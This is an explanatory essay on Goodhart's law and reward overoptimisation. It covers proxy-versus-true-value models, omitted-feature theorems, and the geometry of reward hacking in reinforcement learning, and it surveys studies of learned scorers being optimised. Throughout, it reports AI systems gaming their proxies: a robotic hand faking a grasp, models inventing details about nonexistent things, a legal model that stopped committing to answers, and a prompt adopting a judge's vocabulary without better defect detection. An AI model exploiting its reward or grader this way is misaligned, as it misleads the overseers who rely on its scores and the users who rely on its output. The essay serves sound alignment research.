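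John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* finds it surprisingly hard to construct a simple model in which optimising a proxy does worse than not optimising. If the proxy is true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the best policy under a wide range of assumptions is to maximise the proxy as hard as possible. In the heavy-tailed result, more selection does not always help, but selection still does no worse than a random pick.

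Wentworth also considers a nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. The number of machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to install. The shape of the mould also affects the size of the nails, so the count can be a bad guide to which mould to use. But if the factory starts with a mould that makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both number and size. The count and the value conflict once the factory has made the easy improvements and can make more nails only by sacrificing something else that matters.

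Where a proxy's errors fall matters as much as their size. Wahi illustrates this with five outputs with fixed probabilities and true values, scored by two proxies. The first proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, poor outputs. Under best-of-n, true value rises from 0.31 for a random output to 0.68 at *n* = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as the rare outputs turn up more often. The second proxy gives its highest score to a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, so true value falls from the start.

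Khalaf and colleagues made a similar point with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a reward model. They defined the true reward to match that score except among the top scorers, where it fell as the score rose. If the two differ only in the top 5%, a random response has a 5% chance of falling in that range, but best-of-n selects a response from it about half the time when *n* is 14 and 92% of the time when *n* is 50. As *n* grew, best-of-n first raised the true reward and eventually lowered it.

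Khalaf and colleagues also conclude from a theorem that, as *n* grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. The curve can therefore take four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, improvement followed by decline, and decline followed by improvement, which they call "reward grokking".

The theorem claims this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose reports with marks in the bottom half are worth 0 and those from there to the 99th percentile are worth 1. Reports from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile are padded and worth 0, while the very highest are excellent and worth 1. The expected true value of the best of *n* is then

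(0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9999ⁿ),

which rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold when true value, plotted against the mark, itself turns no more than once.

The table gives the expected true value of the best of *n* in four of these examples. The first row has a different scale from the others.

| Example | *n* = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
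| Independent normal errors | 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| Wahi's first proxy (rare poor outputs overrated) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wahi's second proxy (common poor output overrated) | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Padded reports just below the very top | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

At *n* = 10, three of the four rows look like successes, so a firm that tested its grader only at that level could not tell from the results which of the three rows applied to it.

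### Goodhart's curse and the four Goodhart effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful system that maximises a proxy U will tend to find the places where U exceeds the true value V. This requires no hostile intention, because the system is searching for large values of U, many of which are overestimates of V. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow with the system's power, because a wider search can find smaller flaws in U.

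According to Arbital's entry, nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse, and choosing the highest score remains the best strategy in the normal case. The result on heavy tails and the examples with rare exploits give some of those conditions. They support the claim that optimisation finds errors, but they do not show that every small error becomes a disaster under enough optimisation pressure.

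A system that treats its score as a provisional estimate and improves it as it learns can still end up pursuing the wrong target. Arbital distinguishes between the true values V, the formal target T that the designers specify, and the system's current estimate U of that target. Learning brings U closer to T but doesn't reduce any gap between T and V. In the entry's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it takes people's objections as evidence about T. Later it studies a brain in detail and concludes that, under the definition, it should give people heroin. It then ignores their objections because they contain no further information about T.

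Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures into four kinds by cause. In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high measurement also selects for noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Their simple model uses normal noise, which makes the effect mild. Thomas and Kwa chose independent errors to study this kind of failure, and the result for heavy-tailed errors implies that it can cancel the whole benefit of selection.

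The *extremal* effect occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The formula relating the two may have been too simple all along, or the situation may change. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Gans's rare exploit is an extremal case because reward is a good guide to quality until the exploit becomes common.

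The *causal* effect requires someone to intervene on the measure, not just choose among existing options. If the firm notices that good reports are long and tells the system to write more pages, the reports get longer, but whatever made the long ones good doesn't change. Wahi describes a production system whose revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

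The *adversarial* effect involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose the firm buys reports from a supplier and pays according to the grader's marks. The supplier can study the grader and fill its reports with whatever earns marks with the least effort. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version, in which the agent knows how the regulator will choose and arranges for the options that pass to serve its own goals. The agent's preferred measure may be uncorrelated with its goal across all options, but become correlated with it among the options the regulator accepts.

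### How far the comparison with overfitting goes

A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* argued that overfitting is a clear enough example of Goodhart's law. Some people in machine learning go further and regard Goodhart's law itself as a form of overfitting.

The reader's claim fits the equation U = V + E. The options are the possible settings of a network, U is how well a setting performs on the training data, V is how well it performs on new data, and E is the part of U that comes from chance features of the training sample. Training compares a huge number of settings, so it tends to favour those that benefit from these chance features. This is the optimiser's curse, with sampling as the source of error. The broader claim goes too far, because a goal representation can also have errors that do not come from sampling.

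The difference matters most for how much more data helps. In the normal example, suppose the firm averages four independent markings of each report, which reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The expected true value of the best of 100 then rises from 1.77 to 2.24, close to the 2.51 a perfect grader would achieve. Averaging would not reduce a padding bonus that all the markings share.

To prevent overfitting, engineers use early stopping, which means ending training when performance on held-out data begins to worsen. This works because the held-out data give an unbiased measure of what they care about. The firm could use the same method against Goodhart problems by stopping optimisation when report quality begins to fall, but it would need a measure of quality that does not share the grader's errors.

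Regularisation, which discourages extreme or complicated solutions in ordinary training, also helps here in part. If the grader's errors all lie within a range of M points, the average gap between score and true value can change by at most M√(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the change is at most a tenth of M. For the best of 100 reports, at about 3.6 nats, the bound is larger than M and adds no restriction, because the average gap can't change by more than M anyway.

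Distance is also a poor guide to which changes are dangerous. In another of Wahi's examples, a shift of 0.28 nats moves the system away from an overrated output, while a shift of only 0.013 nats moves it towards that output and widens the gap between score and true value. According to the reply to the reader in the comments on *Constructing Goodhart*, overfitting does fit the essay's model, but most of the usual cures are specific to it and do not help with Goodhart problems in, for example, management.

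## How optimisation sacrifices what the representation leaves out

A goal representation can cause harm by leaving something out, even if everything it rewards is worth having. Suppose the firm's grader marks reports on their evidence alone, with no random error, and the writing system has ten pages to fill. A page that explains the argument earns no marks, so the system gains marks by replacing it with another page of evidence. The analysts might welcome the first few replacements. If the system keeps going, they get ten pages of evidence they can't follow.

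### Features that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of this problem. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value, and true utility rises with every one of them. Each feature has a lowest possible value. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, limits which states are feasible, so beyond some point increasing one feature means reducing another. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

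In their example, a company ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the company puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. Whichever two features the company chooses for the proxy, true utility eventually drops below its starting value.

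Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. To see why, suppose the optimiser settled on a state in which diversity was above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which omits diversity. Using those resources to increase advertising revenue would raise the proxy. The state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy score, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

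This argument works no matter how much people value diversity, but it requires that reducing a missing feature always frees resources. If healthy workers produce more, a factory that measures only its output still has a reason to keep them healthy, so the theorem would not apply to their health.

### A worked example

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and a state is feasible only if

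2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has *x* = *y* = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising *x* drives *y* to 0, which leaves 2ˣ ≤ 19, so *x* and true utility are both about 4.25.

The table shows one path to that end, starting at (3, 3). The optimiser first uses up spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness.

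| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | True utility *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The first adds about 0.42 units of happiness, and the last adds only 0.08. The optimiser gives up both because doing so raises *x* each time.

Optimising the proxy from (3, 3) lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2) leads to the same final state but raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, so whether optimisation does harm here depends on the true utility of the starting state.

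### When the sacrifice leaves people worse off

Driving a feature to its minimum can still be an improvement, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition, *compactness*, sets aside the lower limits on features and requires that, for every utility level *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any one direction must lead to states that either violate the resource constraint or are worse than *u*.

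They proved that compactness holds exactly when optimising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true utility down to any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth's example satisfies compactness. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to about 4.32, and true utility would end at about −5.68. The usual reason compactness holds is diminishing returns. Under some technical assumptions, it holds if the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on a feature shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

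Neth objects that compactness does not show that optimisation will do harm, because the guarantee depends on how far the omitted features can fall. His example satisfies compactness, but when beauty cannot fall below zero, an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) makes things better.

He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*))) keeps utility between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The optimiser therefore ends up in the same corner and misses the same better states, but compactness no longer holds.

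Neth proposes two other conditions, which concern how much the omitted features matter:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance and the theorem on omitted features together imply that optimising the proxy does not lead to the best state. Minimal Balance does not determine whether the final state is better or worse than the start. In the happiness example, it holds from both starting points, and optimising from one of them leads to a gain.

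Actual Balance implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition holds when optimisation starts at (3, 3), because true utility there is 6 and no feasible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25. It fails when optimisation starts at (2, 2), where true utility is only 4.

Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also assume less than compactness does about how to measure utility. Compactness depends on the numerical scale, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only identifying the best states.

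Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, since the theorem already implies that the omitted features end at their minimum. It is mainly useful for showing what people would have to check in a particular case. Neth describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the department will eventually do worse research than before. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the current state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced. This reasoning is weaker where things are already bad, as at (2, 2).

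The conditions also don't specify how soon the harm comes, and people may stop optimising long before the final state. Neth measures the harm by subtracting the true utility of the final state from that of the best state. In his example the difference is about 2.40, which is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and maximise true utility instead of the proxy. Compared with the starting state, the final state is 1.75 worse if optimisation starts from (3, 3) and 0.25 better if it starts from (2, 2).

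### Proxies that mention every feature

The theorem would not apply to a proxy that included every feature, but that proxy could still be wrong about how the features combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a proxy that depends on every feature can lead to the worst possible outcome.

They also consider a simpler case, in which researchers know only that a proxy gives the right value to most states. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. If the proxy has the first three values right but gives the crash a value of 1, a strong enough optimiser will crash the trains.

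Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy this bad can exist whenever the researchers tolerate an error on even one state, provided that people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a proxy guaranteed to be right on 99.9% of them could still be this bad. The proof does not establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

### The geometry of sequential decisions

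An agent that acts over time follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Expected reward is therefore a linear function of the point's position, so it always rises fastest in the same direction. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

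Suppose an optimiser starts inside this solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face and cannot go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

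A two-dimensional example shows when this happens. Suppose the two reward vectors have length 1 and point 30° apart. Inside the solid, each unit of distance in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and cos 30°, or 0.87, to the true reward. Once the path reaches a face, the result depends on the direction that points straight out of that face, which the table gives as an angle from the proxy's direction.

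| Where the face points | Change in proxy per unit of distance | Change in true reward per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50° towards the true reward | +0.77 | +0.34 |
| 20° towards the true reward | +0.34 | −0.17 |
| 20° away from the true reward | +0.34 | +0.77 |

The true reward falls only when the face points between the two rewards' directions. A smaller angle between the rewards leaves less room for such faces, so the true reward is less likely to fall. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

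Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the gain in the proxy per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. The faces reached later therefore tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

They measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying accuracy. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 tests. The falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave less weight to future rewards. These results show that the true reward can fall even if nobody has built a loophole into the proxy. The 19.3% figure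 is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because designers do not choose proxies at random.

A proxy that differs only slightly from the true reward can still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final goal. The final goal carries a large reward, but going there commits the agent to a very long time in another state, which lowers its average reward. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal.

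The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop optimising as soon as

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward,

where the length counts only the part of the reward that can affect the ranking of policies. When θ is 30° and the length is 1, the threshold is 0.5. The optimiser may then continue along the face that points 50° towards the true reward, but must stop at both of the 20° faces. At one of these, stopping prevents a loss. At the other, it gives up 0.77 units of true reward for each unit of distance, because the proxy rises at the same rate on both faces and the designers cannot tell them apart.

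In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy is less accurate than the designers believe, the outcome can be as bad as it would be without the rule. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had both rewards, but designers would have to estimate it, for example by having experts judge some of the system's behaviour.

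### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

Designers might hope for a proxy that leaves out some details but never misleads, so that raising it could not lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected values of the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*.

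Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all slight variations of it. The result therefore still holds if the agent can choose only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because the set of these policies also contains an open region.

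This result holds because, when two rewards point in different directions, some third direction raises one and lowers the other. In the 30° example, a step 75° from the proxy's direction, on the side away from the true reward, adds 0.26 to the proxy and subtracts 0.26 from the true reward per unit of distance. In an open region, a small enough step in that direction is always possible.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor perfect, as long as the policies differ in how often they take some action in some state. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning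 the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Their rule of thumb is that designers can omit details if all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

Even the two-room proxy is unsafe if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, it earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

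Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is strict. It covers any disagreement, however small, even between policies that no optimiser would compare. It also covers excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy, such as a robot solving climate change while it learns to wash dishes, which is not a realistic worry. They caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

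*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the result of optimisation with what people had before.

### The reverse Goodhart objection

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong asks why anyone should expect it to be bad when the true utility and the proxy come apart. Let V be true utility and U the proxy, and define another utility function

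V′ = 2U − V.

In ordinary circumstances U and V are about equal, so V′ is about equal to both. If optimisation then raises U from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 6, V′ rises from 10 to 34. People who valued V′ could have used U as their proxy too, and it would have matched their values equally well in ordinary circumstances, but they would be delighted with the result.

Armstrong accepts that maximising a proxy will almost certainly achieve less than maximising true utility directly. But he argues that using a proxy doesn't by itself explain why true utility should eventually *fall*, and that anyone who expects it to fall must know something particular about human values. He also gives a more natural example of good divergence, in which someone who cares about total or average welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy.

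Several commenters replied that V′ is not a fair comparison because its definition contains the proxy, U. One compared it to firing a rifle and then drawing the bullseye where the bullet landed. People choose U because they are aiming at V, and if they had been aiming at V′, their proxy would probably have differed from it in some other way. Armstrong answered that V also equals 2U − V′, so the two are almost equally hard to define. The algebra is symmetrical, but people have their values before they choose a proxy for them, so it would be an unlikely coincidence if those values were V′.

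Another commenter argued that there must be a reason for two quantities to stay correlated outside ordinary circumstances. Maximising gross domestic product (GDP) would lead to an economy unlike any that people have known, where its past correlation with human flourishing is no guide, so flourishing should drift back towards its average. By contrast, there is a reason for GDP to stay correlated with "twice GDP minus flourishing", because that quantity includes GDP.

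This explains why the gains from optimisation might disappear, but not why true utility would end up below average. The result on heavy-tailed errors does not explain that either, since it also predicts a return to the average. A return to the average is still a loss for people who start well above it.

Some people replied that Goodhart had seen measures go wrong when people targeted them and had seen no cases of the reverse. This experience is weaker evidence than it seems, because people investigate targets that backfire but may not notice when a target works better than expected.

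The omitted-feature model gives a more specific answer. In Neth's example, let the proxy be *x* + 3, which treats beauty as fixed at its starting level of 3 and ranks states exactly as *x* does. Then

V′ = 2(*x* + 3) − (*x* + *y*) = *x* − *y* + 6.

At (3, 3), the proxy, V and V′ all equal 6. Optimisation raises the proxy to 7.25 and V′ to 10.25 but lowers V to 4.25. V′ rises so much because people with these values dislike beauty and are glad to lose it. Minimal Balance holds for V but fails for V′, whose best state has no beauty.

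In this model, expecting harm means expecting people to want most of the omitted features. This is often reasonable. Clear explanations and community well-being take effort to maintain, and designers may omit them because they are hard to measure, even though people value them. But a proxy for research success also omits things people don't want, such as pointless meetings, and a department that maximised publications might cut those first.

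## Measurements of what happens when learned scorers are optimised

As a system optimises a proxy, true value can rise, level off or fall. To find out which happens with a particular scorer, researchers need a second, better measure of quality. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but plotting quality against the amount of optimisation takes many judgements, because quality often changes only slightly between levels of optimisation.

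### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one smaller model at a time. The smaller model's score was the proxy and the gold model's score counted as true quality, so the researchers could measure true quality as often as they liked.

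The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, and let the gold score be zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

Here α sets the size of the gains and β sets how quickly losses overtake them. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

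| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which all the gains are gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The best-of-*n* formula was tested more strictly than most fitted curves. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

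If the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal effect, in which optimised responses stop resembling those the reward model was trained on. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

### Model size and data

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every model size, while β fell as size increased. A small fall in β can have a large effect: with α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

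More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), one of several later papers that build on these results, points out that the original work gives no explicit law for the amount of data.

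The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model did not overfit to the reward model any faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

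Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as length.

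### Limits of a synthetic gold standard

Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a small reward model with 12 million parameters.

| *n* | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
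| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. On this riddle, the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also scores the pothole answer above the usual answer, a sponge, so the experiment's measure of true quality contains errors too.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on feedback like that would score the hand's behaviour as a successful grasp.

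The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same kind of response, optimisation can produce more of those responses without a visible fall in the gold score, and the curves would then underestimate the damage.

### Quality that levels off

A larger experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found much less of a decline. They trained language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against proxy reward models of similar size. They matched the proxies so that each picked the better response in about 80% of held-out pairs. Their gold score was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, and language models from other families agreed with it on 85% to 87% of test pairs.

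They measured how much of the proxy's gain was real with a *capture index*:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

The index is 0 if the gold score rises as much as the proxy score, 1 if the gold score does not rise at all, and above 1 if it falls. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the language model and proxy. Between a third and three-fifths of the apparent improvement was therefore real. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed about level, so almost none of the proxy score's later gain was real.

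The largest fall from a peak in the main runs was 0.10 standard deviations. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the small size of this fall to the KL penalty, and some of their evidence supports this. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs, and when they added one, it worked like stopping early. A level curve may therefore mean only that the system stopped near its peak, and it does not show that the scorer would hold up under more optimisation.

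A third measure supports the claim that the language models improved overall. After the Qwen model was trained against the Qwen proxy, two language-model judges preferred its responses to those of the starting models 67% of the time.

The amount of training data again had a large effect. In best-of-64 selection, the capture index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Using a proxy and language model from the same family had little effect. Proxies overscored their own family's responses by about 0.1 standard deviations, but optimisation didn't increase this bias. This is mildly reassuring about shared blind spots, though all the proxies learned from the same pool of data.

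### What the scorers paid for

Two proxies with the same accuracy led to very different behaviour. Neither could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang, Du and colleagues tested the trained models on 300 factual questions and about 300 more on studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. An honest model would admit that it could not verify these nonexistent things.

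| Language model | Proxy | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
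| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Factual accuracy fell in all four pairings, even though the average gold score had risen. The training prompts rarely contained questions about nonexistent things, so the models must have learned these habits on other prompts. An average over ordinary prompts can look stable while performance on an important minority of questions falls sharply.

Both proxies also failed to penalise sycophancy. They gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that did not, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for the sycophantic answers. Training still left the rate of sycophancy roughly unchanged, because the proxies did not reward it either. This fits the theory that optimisation amplifies an error only if the error raises the score relative to the alternatives.

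Wang, Du and colleagues also removed particular features from responses and rescored them. When the Qwen model was trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35% of the excess proxy score by the end of training. At step 100 its contribution was negative, because formatting raised the gold score more than the proxy score. Best-of-n selection showed no such effect, as it can only choose from responses the original model writes. Differences in length were associated with 14% to 30% of the excess, but this estimate is a correlation and overlaps with the contribution from formatting.

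The same kind of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training in three series of larger open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It then stayed level during later training on tasks with checkable answers. Some of that formatting may be useful to readers, so the rise does not measure lost quality.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a hand-written formula instead of a learned scorer, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with the reward

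1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

Each quantity was the number of standard deviations above or below the original model's average, with a cap of 3 in either direction. The formula did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The researchers separately recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 and the true reward stayed near zero, although the model's performance collapsed. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The figures imply that the average true reward on those questions fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because before training the 40% of responses that were wrong offset most of the 50% that were right.

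Length had the smallest weight in the formula but changed the most relative to its spread. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, while citations rose from 0.06 per response to 0.61. The formula rewarded extra words up to about 308, but the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce). By the second half of training, the average response had 250 tokens. Because the model was instructed to put its answer last, many responses may have been cut off before the answer.

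The model may therefore have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have learned to write until it reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell which, and a test with a higher limit would help. The model was right in 65.7% of the roughly 35 cases it answered, but in only one of five on a smaller test set. These samples are too small to show whether it kept its legal ability.

There was no sign of an early improvement like the one in Gao's curves. By step 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 questions had already fallen from 50% to 33%, although the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. That figure is probably an average per token, because a divergence of 0.007 nats between whole responses could change accuracy by about 6 points at most.

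A second score, which the researchers designed to detect responses that merely look authoritative, also failed. It depended mostly on length, so it reached its maximum as the responses got longer. The study covers one model and one training run with a deliberately poor reward. It shows how a system can fail when the reward ignores correctness, but it does not show how often developers make that mistake.

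### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can also optimise a prompt that a system reuses, without changing the model's weights. Wahi compares this with training weights and selecting outputs. In the five-output example, a restricted method meant to represent prompt editing ended with a true value of 0.60 when optimising the proxy that overrates rare outputs, compared with 0.40 for flexible optimisation and 0.10 for best-of-n. But limiting what an optimiser can change offers little protection if it can still easily produce the output that the proxy overrates. With the proxy that overrates a common output, the same restricted method's true value fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

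These figures come from exact calculations on invented outputs. For evidence from working systems, Wahi draws on an earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). On a test of 47 contract-analysis cases, an exploit raised the pass rate from 68.1% to 100%. In another incident, which is damage from bad data, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. Neither incident shows how quality changes as optimisation increases.

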